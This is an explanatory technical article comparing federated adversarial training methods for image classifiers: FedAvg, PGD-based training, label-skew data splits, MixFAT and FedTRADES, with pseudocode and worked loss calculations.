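# Federated adversarial training methods compared: FedPGD, FedTRADES, FedMART and FedGAIRAT when clients hold different data

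## Background: adversarial training carried out by many clients

Federated adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist deliberately altered inputs while the training data stays with its owners. It combines federated learning with adversarial training. In federated learning, many data owners, called clients, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data, and a central server averages the copies. In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs that an attacker would choose. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) took the first known steps towards combining the two. The likely users are institutions that cannot share records. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives biomedicine and finance as examples, where fooling the model might cause a misdiagnosis or a large financial loss.

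### Federated averaging

The standard way to run federated learning is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with mobile phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each client then trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps that lower the loss (a number measuring how wrong the predictions are), and makes E passes, or local epochs, over its own data. The outcome is that client's local model. The client sends the parameters of this model back, keeps the data, and the server computes a weighted average:

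$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k^{t}$$

Here $\theta_k^{t}$ stands for the parameters of client k's local model at the end of round t, K for the number of clients taking part, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on client k, and n for the total. A client with 900 of 1,000 images therefore gets a weight of 0.9. The average $\theta^{t+1}$ is the new global model, and the next round begins from it.

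If every client took just one gradient step on all its data per round, this average would equal one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps per round to reduce the number of rounds, because communication limits training on phones far more than computation does. With many steps, the equality no longer holds, and the average of several neural networks is not guaranteed to be a good network. They tested this with pairs of digit recognisers, training the two networks in each pair on separate samples of 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was bad. When they started from the same parameters, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The second result is the relevant one for FedAvg, because all clients start each round from the same parameters.

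Those two samples came from the same distribution. Such data is called IID (independent and identically distributed), while data whose distribution differs from client to client is non-IID. To test FedAvg on non-IID data, the same team sorted images of handwritten digits by label and divided them so that most clients held images of only two digits. With five local epochs and batches of ten images, a small convolutional network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on IID data and 229 rounds on the sorted data. The team took this as strong evidence that FedAvg is robust to non-IID data, but the experiment used ordinary, non-adversarial training on an easy task.

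### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

A federated model is as easy to fool as any other. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that adding a hardly perceptible perturbation to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) found that a large number of these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, still fooled a classifier that received them through a cellphone camera.

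A meaningful test must limit how much an attacker can change an image, because an attacker with no limit could turn a cat into a dog. The usual limit in this literature is the L-infinity bound, which caps the largest change to any single input value. Digital images typically store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a bound of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each one up or down by at most 8 of the original levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes are enough to fool a model. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the output by εmn. For a fixed ε, this increase grows with the number of inputs, and even a 32 by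 32 colour image has 3,072 of them.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of training against such an attacker as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its true class and δ the perturbation. The loss L is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most raises the loss on one image. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to make that worst-case loss small on average.

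No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), a search in repeated small steps:

$$x^{(j+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(j)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(j)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each input value to increase the loss. PGD moves each value by the step size α in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then limits its total change from the original to ε. The search may start at the clean image or at a random point within the bound. Chen and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with a bound of 8/255, so four steps in one direction reach the edge and the rest refine the result. Adversarial training runs this search on every batch of images, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered images instead of the clean ones.

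To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly without outliers. This supports their view that PGD is about the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, though it cannot rule out rare perturbations that do far more damage. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, their network's accuracy on clean images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on attacked images was no more than 45.8% against the hardest attack they tried.

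### The combined loop

Federated adversarial training puts this procedure inside each client's part of a FedAvg round. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, set out the general framework, which comes down to five steps:

1. The client downloads the global model.
2. It runs PGD on a batch of its own images, using its own current model to compute the gradients.
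3. It updates that model on the attacked images, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for the agreed number of local epochs.
4. It uploads the parameters of its local model.
5. The server averages the local models into the next global model.

In theory, splitting the data across clients leaves the objective unchanged, because the inner maximisation treats each image separately and the pooled objective is exactly the weighted sum of the clients' own objectives. In practice, each client attacks its own model, which moves away from the other clients' models as local training goes on. The attacked images in step 2 therefore depend on both the client's data and the current state of its model. Step 2 also takes a lot of computation, since ten PGD steps mean ten extra gradient computations for each update. Chen and colleagues therefore concentrate on a handful of well-equipped institutions rather than thousands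 of phones.

The attacks considered here alter the inputs a trained model receives at test time. Malicious clients that poison the training by sending harmful updates are a separate threat, with separate defences.

Shah and colleagues compared central and federated training on CIFAR-10 with five clients and one local epoch per round. Ordinary federated training on IID data gave one of their networks 87% accuracy on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. Federated adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 42% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 74.5%. Central adversarial training did practically no better, with 75% on clean images and 42% on attacked ones. With non-IID data, federated adversarial training reached only 67% on clean images and 36% on attacked ones. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore came from the uneven data, and hardly any from federation itself.

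Zizzo and colleagues also found a modest gap between central and federated training in an idealised set-up. When 51 clients held equal shares of CIFAR-10 and adversarially perturbed half of each batch, accuracy under attack was 35.6%, compared with 38.6% for central training. On a more realistic dataset of handwritten characters, divided among 3,500 users, training failed to converge when clients perturbed half or all of each batch from the start. It converged only when they began with a tenth and raised the share later.

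### Natural and robust accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them within a fixed bound. The attack belongs to the number. Most of the papers on federated adversarial training draw on the same five, nearly always with full access to the model's parameters:

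- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes several smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result to the bound.
- PGD-20 takes 20 steps of projected gradient descent, often from a random starting point.
- CW raises a different loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. It goes back to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and robustness papers commonly run it with PGD steps.
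- AutoAttack (AA) runs four attacks that need no tuning: two improved versions of PGD with different losses, a further gradient-based attack, and one that only queries the model.

A model's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps and 46.8% under CW. Adding steps does not always make a test reliable. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two weaknesses in standard PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes when a model is extremely confident, so the attack stalls and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid this and ran it on over 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases it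 gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. When PGD-20 and AutoAttack disagree about which method is better, the AutoAttack result is more reliable.

### Simulating clients with different data

Standard image datasets are not divided by client, so researchers have to split them among simulated clients. Most work on federated adversarial training studies label skew, in which clients hold the classes in different proportions. Chen and colleagues define label skew as the case where the class frequencies $p_i(y)$ differ between clients i, but the distribution of images within each class, $p_i(x \mid y)$, is the same for all clients. For example, one hospital may see more fractures than another, but a fracture looks the same in both. A client's majority classes are those of which it holds many examples, and its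 minority classes are those of which it holds few or none.

One way to give clients different data uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to one. For each class, Chen and colleagues draw such a list with parameter β and give every client its share of that class. A large β makes the shares nearly equal, while a small β gives almost all of a class to one or two clients. By default, they use β = 0.1 and five clients, which leaves some clients with no examples of some classes.

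Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, had earlier used the Dirichlet distribution the other way round, to draw the mix of classes within each client. As their parameter approaches zero, each client holds one class, and as it grows without limit, all clients have the same mix. Drawing by client allowed them to give each client exactly 500 images, whereas drawing class by class leaves clients with different totals and therefore different weights in the FedAvg average. The Dirichlet split is still common practice. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses it with a parameter of 0.5 and describes that as severe, so β = 0.1, which skews the data further, is a harsh test.

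The other way to split the data, from Shah and colleagues, uses fixed proportions instead of random ones. It divides the classes equally among the K clients. Given a skew parameter s, each client receives (100 − (K−1)s)% of the data in each class assigned to it and s% of the data in every other class. With five clients and s = 2, these shares are 92% and 2%.

These are percentages of a class, not of a client's data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and with five clients, each owns two classes. Each client gets 4,600 images from each class it owns and 100 from each of the other eight, for a total of 10,000, so each minority class makes up 1% of its data. Setting s to 20 would give every client a fifth of each class, which is the IID case. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also uses this split. It gives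 every client some examples of every class and all clients equal weight, while the Dirichlet split at β = 0.1 does neither.

### The four names, and an example

Chen and colleagues created FedPGD, FedTRADES, FedMART and FedGAIRAT as baselines for CalFAT, their own method for label skew. They took four established methods of central adversarial training (standard PGD training, TRADES, MART and GAIRAT) and ran each inside the clients' local updates. The server runs FedAvg in all four, but they differ in how a client computes a loss from clean and attacked images.

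The names vary between papers. Zhu and colleagues also run PGD training, TRADES and MART on the clients, but label each baseline "FAT" and list the local method beside it. Their plain "FAT" corresponds to FedPGD. Zizzo and colleagues had already used "FAT" for a procedure that mixes clean and attacked images, which Chen and colleagues renamed MixFAT.

A small invented example makes the four losses easier to compare. One client has two images, one from a majority class and one from a minority class, and its model classifies images into three classes. Each prediction below lists the probabilities of the true class, the more likely wrong class and the remaining class, in that order.

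| Image | Clean prediction | Attacked prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Minority class | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.8, 0.15 |

The model classifies the majority-class image correctly until the attack raises the rival class's probability from 0.2 to 0.5. It misclassifies the minority-class image even before the attack, which makes that prediction only slightly worse. On these two images its natural accuracy is 50% and its robust accuracy is zero. In real training each method would produce a different model, and TRADES also searches for perturbations differently, so the attacked predictions would differ. The example uses the same predictions for every method so that any difference in the results comes from the loss alone.

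## FedPGD: every client trains on worst-case examples

FedPGD is the simplest of the four methods. Each client attacks all its training images with PGD and minimises the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked images, just as Mądry and colleagues do in central training. Client k, which holds $n_k$ images, works on this objective:

$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\; \max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_k,\, x_{kj}+\delta_j,\, y_{kj})$$

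One client's update in one round looks like this, with η as the learning rate:

```
input: global model θ, the client's own images and labels
θ_k ← θ
repeat for E local epochs:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        x' ← x
        repeat 10 times:
            g  ← gradient of L(θ_k, x', y) with respect to x'
            x' ← x' + (2/255) · sign(g)
            x' ← clip every value of x' to within 8/255 of x
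        θ_k ← θ_k − η · gradient of the mean L(θ_k, x', y) with respect to θ_k
send θ_k to the server
```

Chen and colleagues use these attack settings. Their clients train with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step into the next. All five clients train for one local epoch in each of 150 rounds.

The last line of the inner loop treats x' as fixed, even though x' depends on θ_k. Danskin's theorem, which *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2022) uses in its analysis, justifies this shortcut when the inner problem has a single maximiser and the attack finds it. Ten steps of PGD only come close to the maximum, so in practice the client follows an approximate gradient.

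*Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) uses the name FedPGD for an unrelated method that outlines medical instruments in X-ray images.

### The cost of the attack

Ordinary training needs one forward pass per batch to compute predictions and one backward pass to compute gradients. Each PGD step adds one more of each. If a client attacks a share r of each batch with s steps, Aldahdooh and colleagues estimate that it does about 1 + rs times as much computation as in ordinary training. FedPGD attacks every example with ten steps, so the factor is about 11. Communication does not increase, because the model sent between client and server stays the same size.

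The measured slowdown is smaller than the expected factor of 11. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020) reports times for centralized training on CIFAR-10 with the same ten steps of 2/255. Adversarial training increased the training time from 1.1 to 6.8 hours for one network (a factor of 6.2) and from 2.2 to 14.7 hours for a larger one (a factor of 6.7). A likely reason for the smaller slowdown is that an attack step needs gradients only for the image, while a training step also needs them for the parameters. If an attack step takes two thirds as long as a training step, the expected factor falls to about 7.7.

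Some federated systems save computation by using a weaker attack. *SAFE* (2026), a method for brain-computer interfaces, replaces PGD with single-step FGSM because its clients have little computing power. This reduces the factor to about 2, but single-step training can leave a model open to stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a large photo classifier on a single-step attack closely related to FGSM. With a bound of 8 colour levels, the model classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack and 3.0% under the multi-step version.

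### The loss on the two example images

FedPGD uses only the attacked predictions from the invented example. The model gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on the majority-class image and 0.05 on the minority-class image, so the losses are −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00. The minority-class image therefore contributes about 3.3 times as much to the total loss.

This helps the minority class less than it seems to, because the client adds up the loss over all its images. In Shah and colleagues' fixed split with five clients, a client holds 4,600 images of each majority class and 100 of each minority class. If every image had the same loss as its counterpart in the example, one majority class would contribute about 4,200 to the sum and one minority class about 300, a ratio of 14 to 1.

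The gradients are even more lopsided. With softmax cross-entropy, each image raises the score of its true class with a strength of one minus that class's predicted probability. That strength is 0.6 for a majority-class image and 0.95 for a minority-class image, only 1.6 times as large, even though the minority-class image's loss is 3.3 times as large. Summed over all the images, the strengths are 2,760 for the majority class and 95 for the minority class, or 29 to 1. Each image also lowers the scores of all the other classes, so if a client has no images of a class, its training data only lowers that class's score.

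### MixFAT: attacking part of each batch

MixFAT, the earlier method of Zizzo and colleagues, lets a client leave some images clean. If the client attacks $m_k$ of its $n_k$ images, its objective is:

$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \frac{1}{n_k}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m_k} L(\theta_k,\, \tilde{x}_{kj},\, y_{kj}) + \sum_{j=m_k+1}^{n_k} L(\theta_k,\, x_{kj},\, y_{kj})\right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{kj}$ is the image after the PGD attack. The adversarial share is $r = m_k/n_k$, and clients apply it to each batch. A share of 1 gives FedPGD, and a share of 0 gives ordinary federated training. If clients run a ten-step attack on half of each batch, training takes 6 times the compute of ordinary training, down from 11 times when they attack every image.

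If the client attacks a random half of its images each time, the majority-class image has a loss of 0.36 when clean and 0.92 when attacked, for an average of 0.64. The minority-class image has losses of 2.30 and 3.00, for an average of 2.65. The ratio of minority-class to majority-class loss is 4.2, up from 3.3 when every image is attacked, because in this example the attack proportionally increases the loss more on the image that the model had classified correctly.

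Mixing clean and attacked images in a batch comes from centralized training. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 16 of the 32 images in each batch but gave each attacked image only 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so attacked images carried 23% of the total weight. MixFAT weights all images equally and controls the balance only through the share of images it attacks.

The approach is still in use. Aldahdooh and colleagues attack half of every batch, and *FedProphet* (2024), which addresses clients with little memory, includes Zizzo and colleagues' method as a baseline under the name jFAT. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) weights the local loss on each clean image by α and the loss on its attacked version by 1 − α.

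Keeping clean images in the loss generally raises natural accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. On IID CIFAR-10 data, Chen and colleagues measured 79.6% natural accuracy and 37.6% accuracy under PGD-20 for MixFAT, which does this, compared with 75.9% and 42.2% for FedPGD. On skewed labels, the two methods are about equally robust.

### The first experiments

Zizzo and colleagues ran their idealised test with 51 clients on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. All clients took part in every round. The robust accuracies below are for PGD attacks with 40 steps on MNIST, 15 on Fashion-MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

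| Dataset | Natural, central | Natural, federated | Robust, central | Robust, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.15% | 99.09% | 92.76% | 90.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.33% | 88.67% | 80.35% | 69.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.20% | 70.29% | 38.58% | 35.59% |

Robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell 11 points, though the paper calls these losses modest. The conditions were also favourable because, at least on the two MNIST datasets, clients sent their updates after a single batch, so their models had almost no time to diverge before the server averaged them.

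The more realistic dataset, FE-MNIST, contains handwritten characters in 62 classes. The server picked three clients per round for 2,500 rounds, and each trained for one local epoch in batches of ten images. This made 7,500 client updates, an average of about two for each of the 3,500 users. The attack took up to 40 steps of size 0.01, with the perturbation bounded by 0.3.

Training did not converge when the share was 0.5 or 1.0 from the start, so Zizzo and colleagues kept it at 0.1 for the first 200 rounds. They then tried final shares from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.8 gave the highest robust accuracy.

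| Training on FE-MNIST | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no attack | 82.61% | 0.0% |
| Federated, share 0.1, then 0.5 | 74.81% | 27.68% |
| Federated, share 0.1, then 0.8 | 72.28% | 33.69% |
| Central, share 0.1 at first | 82.11% | 37.21% |

A share of 0.5 therefore failed when used from the start but worked after 200 gentler rounds, which suggests that the difficulty lies early in training. Central training also failed at 0.5 and 1.0 without a gentler start, so federation cannot be the only cause. The central run in the table used a different optimiser, Adam, so the comparison is not exact, but federation seems to have reduced natural accuracy (by about 10 points) more than robust accuracy (by 3.5 points).

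These robust accuracies are probably too high. When Zizzo and colleagues attacked with 100 steps and 40 random restarts, every model trained on FE-MNIST lost another 10 to 20 points, and they could not explain such a large drop. The drop is several times the 3.5-point gap between central and federated training, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much robustness is lost through federation.

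The results also depended on the settings. Raising the share after 400 rounds instead of 200 slowed convergence considerably, and so did using batches larger than ten. Larger batches may slow convergence partly because each client takes fewer gradient steps. With one local epoch, a client with 200 images takes 20 steps in batches of ten but only four in batches of fifty. Zizzo and colleagues point out that some federated systems do not allow a careful search for good settings, because nobody has access to all the data. A schedule that needs the right share and switching round is therefore harder to use in practice than in a simulation.

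### Why a smaller share at the start might help

The best available explanation comes from central training. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) compared training runs with different perturbation bounds. With a large bound, the gradients were small during the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, and the parameters stayed close to their random starting values. Some runs ended with a constant classifier, which gives the same output for every image. The paper also proved that, for linear models, no classifier has a lower adversarial loss than a constant one once the bound is large enough. Clean images in the batch would counter this, because classifying them correctly still lowers the loss.

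A large bound also makes the gradients erratic. A tiny change in the parameters can lead the attack to a very different perturbation, and the gradient then jumps. For two sets of parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how much the gradient of the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$ can change:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le a\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon b$$

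The constants a and b describe how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of parameters approach each other, but the second does not, so the gradient can still jump suddenly. If only a share r of the images is attacked, averaging the clean and adversarial gradients turns the second term into $2r\varepsilon b$. Cutting r to a tenth therefore lowers this worst-case limit as much as cutting the bound $\varepsilon$ to a tenth.

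Liu and colleagues found that gradually raising the bound to 0.4 when training on MNIST reduced the error under a 50-step PGD attack from 8.6% to 6.6%. It also made training work over a wider range of learning rates. Gradually raising the learning rate had no similar benefit.

Gupta and colleagues, whose work Zizzo and colleagues name as an inspiration for their schedule, explain why a gentle start should do little harm. They tested a fully trained model on adversarial images made with its earlier parameters. It misclassified images made with parameters from the first epochs hardly more often than clean ones, so training on those images had probably done little to make it robust. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the early adversarial images with clean ones, the larger network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 48.5% to 49.7% and its training time fell from 14.7 to 7.8 hours.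 Switching too late, after the learning rate had dropped, lowered both natural and robust accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues likewise found that long delays could lower accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%.

Applying any of this to FE-MNIST is conjecture. Liu and colleagues varied the bound but not the share, and Gupta and colleagues worked with networks that also trained successfully without a delay. Federation might make training harder still, because if gradients jump, clients that start a round from the same global model could end it far apart, and averaging only three of them would do little to smooth this out. Zizzo and colleagues did not measure the distance between their local models, but central training also failed at the same shares, so the instability can arise without federation.

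## FedTRADES: a separate penalty for predictions that change under attack

FedTRADES uses separate loss terms for classifying images correctly and resisting attacks, whereas FedPGD covers both with one loss on the attacked image. Every client runs TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced for centralized training.

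### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may misclassify the image even without an attack, or it may classify the clean image correctly but change its answer under some perturbation within the bound. In the latter case the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Zhang and colleagues call the share of images that fail without an attack the natural error, and the share that fail only under attack the boundary error. No image can belong to both groups, so the two shares add up to the robust error:

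$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

In the invented example, the robust error is 100%. The minority-class image accounts for the natural error of 50%, and the majority-class image for the boundary error of 50%.

Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose class alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but an attacker can move every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a natural error of 50%, but attacks can't change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

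### From the two errors to a loss

Error counts have no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses. The derivation assumes two classes, with a label Y of +1 or −1 and a score f(X) whose sign is the prediction. TRADES replaces the natural error with the usual φ(f(X)Y), where φ is a loss, such as the logistic loss, that is large when its argument is negative.

An image counts towards the boundary error if its clean prediction is correct and some X′ within the bound has a score of the opposite sign. Dropping the condition that the clean prediction is correct can only increase the count. What remains is whether f(X) and f(X′) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. As φ is at least 1 for negative arguments, this gives

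$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}} \;\le\; \Pr\left[\text{some } X' \text{ flips the prediction}\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

for any positive λ. The label Y has disappeared from the right-hand side. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because images without labels can then help to estimate the penalty. Under label skew it has a cost.

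For more than two classes the method is a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues replace φ with the cross-entropy, both between the clean prediction and the label and between the clean and attacked predictions, and turn 1/λ into a weight on the second term. The cross-entropy between two predictions equals their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which no perturbation can change. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, write the loss with the KL divergence alone. With β for the weight, and p(x) for the list of class probabilities that the model predicts for x, the objective is:

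$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c} p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The sum runs over the classes c. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

This β, the KL weight, is unrelated to the β of the Dirichlet split. The two are easy to confuse because the KL weight is named "beta" in the TRADES code, and the Dirichlet parameter has the same name in the code that Chen and colleagues published for their federated experiments.

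### The local update

Putting the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues inside the client's loop, with the attack settings that Chen and colleagues use, gives this update:

```
input: global model θ, the client's own images and labels, weight β
θ_k ← θ
repeat for E local epochs:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        p  ← prediction of θ_k on x
        x' ← x + 0.001 · Gaussian noise
        repeat 10 times:
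            q  ← prediction of θ_k on x'
            g  ← gradient of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to x'
            x' ← x' + (2/255) · sign(g)
            x' ← clip every value of x' to within 8/255 of x
        loss ← mean of L(θ_k, x, y) + β · KL(prediction on x ‖ prediction on x')
        θ_k ← θ_k − η · gradient of loss with respect to θ_k
send θ_k to the server
```

The attack maximises the KL term instead of the cross-entropy used in FedPGD, so it searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, whatever the label. It needs noise at the start because the two predictions are identical at the clean image. The divergence there is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and the search could not take a first step.

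Each FedTRADES update processes both the clean and the attacked batch, so it takes about 12 times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for FedPGD.

### The loss on the two example images

With a weight of 6, which Zhang and colleagues use in their main experiments, the losses are:

| Image | Clean cross-entropy | KL divergence | Penalty (6 × KL) | Total loss |
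|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 0.36 | 0.208 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| Minority class | 2.30 | 0.033 | 0.20 | 2.50 |

The minority-class image still has the larger loss, but only by a factor of 1.6, down from 3.3 in FedPGD. The penalty makes up 78% of the loss on the majority-class image but only 8% on the minority-class image, whose prediction hardly changes under attack.

Some papers put the attacked prediction first in the divergence, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order. Swapping the two predictions here gives penalties of 1.41 and 0.17, so the contrast does not depend on the order.

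### A target that comes from the client's own model

FedPGD uses an attacked image's label as the target, while the FedTRADES penalty uses the client's own prediction on the clean image, which is only as accurate as the client's model. For the majority-class image, this prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.7, so matching it restores the correct answer. For the minority-class image, it gives a wrong class 0.7 and the true class 0.1. Matching that prediction perfectly would reduce the penalty to zero, but the model would misclassify the image with or without the attack.

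The boundary error counts only images that the model classifies correctly when clean, so that image contributes nothing to it. The penalty still applies to the image because the derivation dropped that condition. This may matter little on balanced data once the model classifies most training images correctly, but on skewed data the wrong targets are likely to fall mainly on the minority classes. Chen and colleagues used FedGAIRAT to train five clients for one epoch from a well-trained global model, and the resulting local models had a natural accuracy of 0% in 29 of the 50 combinations of client and class. Zhu and colleagues argue that attacked images inherit the bias of the local model that generates them. In FedTRADES, the same bias also enters through the target.

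The update differentiates both predictions, so the penalty pulls them towards each other. On the minority-class image, the penalty raises the true class's score for the attacked version with a strength of 0.30 but lowers it for the clean version with a strength of 0.40. The clean cross-entropy raises the clean version's score with a strength of 0.90, so the model still learns the correct class from this image, though the penalty doesn't contribute to that. On the majority-class image, the penalty raises the true class's score for the attacked version with a strength of 1.80 and lowers it for the clean version with a strength of 1.47, which is a net push towards the true class.

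An attack that maximises the KL term could even favour a perturbation that improves the prediction. Suppose a perturbation of the minority-class image raised the probability of the true class from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowered that of the wrong class from 0.7 to 0.4. The penalty would be 1.52 instead of 0.20, so the attack would favour this perturbation. Training would then push the attacked prediction back towards the wrong class, while pulling the clean prediction somewhat towards the right one.

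Majority classes also have more images, which widens the gap further. If every image resembles its counterpart in the example, the penalties in Shah and colleagues' fixed split sum to about 5,750 for the 4,600 images of one majority class and 20 for the 100 images of one minority class, a ratio of 287 to 1. For the clean cross-entropy, the ratio is only 7 to 1. Almost all of the robustness penalty therefore comes from the majority classes.

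TRADES can be defended here because a model cannot be robust on an image that it misclassifies when clean. It therefore makes sense to let the cross-entropy term correct the clean prediction first, which also improves the target. It is unclear whether this happens fast enough on a client with 100 images of a class, before the server averages the models. If a client has no images of a class, neither term can train the model on that class.

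All this is an argument from the form of the loss, not a measured effect. A direct test would train FedTRADES on one skewed split in three versions:

- the standard loss
- a loss without the KL term on images whose clean prediction is wrong
- a control that drops the KL term on an equal number of correctly classified images

If wrong targets do harm, the second version should have the highest AutoAttack accuracy on each client's minority classes, and its advantage should shrink on IID data.

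Existing results are consistent with the argument but do not prove it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, FedTRADES is about two points more robust than FedPGD under PGD-20 on IID data, but this lead disappears when labels are skewed. Adding their calibrated loss to FedTRADES raises natural accuracy by 17 points, but it does the same for FedPGD, which has no KL term, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the target. Their method, CalFAT, searches for perturbations with a KL loss but avoids the problem by training on the labels. Because it also calibrates both losses, its higher scores could come from the calibration instead of the change of target.

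### What the weight trades off

A larger β makes the model's predictions change less under attack but usually lowers natural accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from centralized training in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with a range of β values. Perturbations were limited to 0.031, about 8/255, and the test attack was 20-step PGD.

| Weight β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
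|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each point of natural accuracy lost brings a steadily smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered natural accuracy by about four points, while raising it from 3 to 5 added one point and lowered natural accuracy by two. On the easier MNIST digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues recommend weights between 1 and 10 on their code page.

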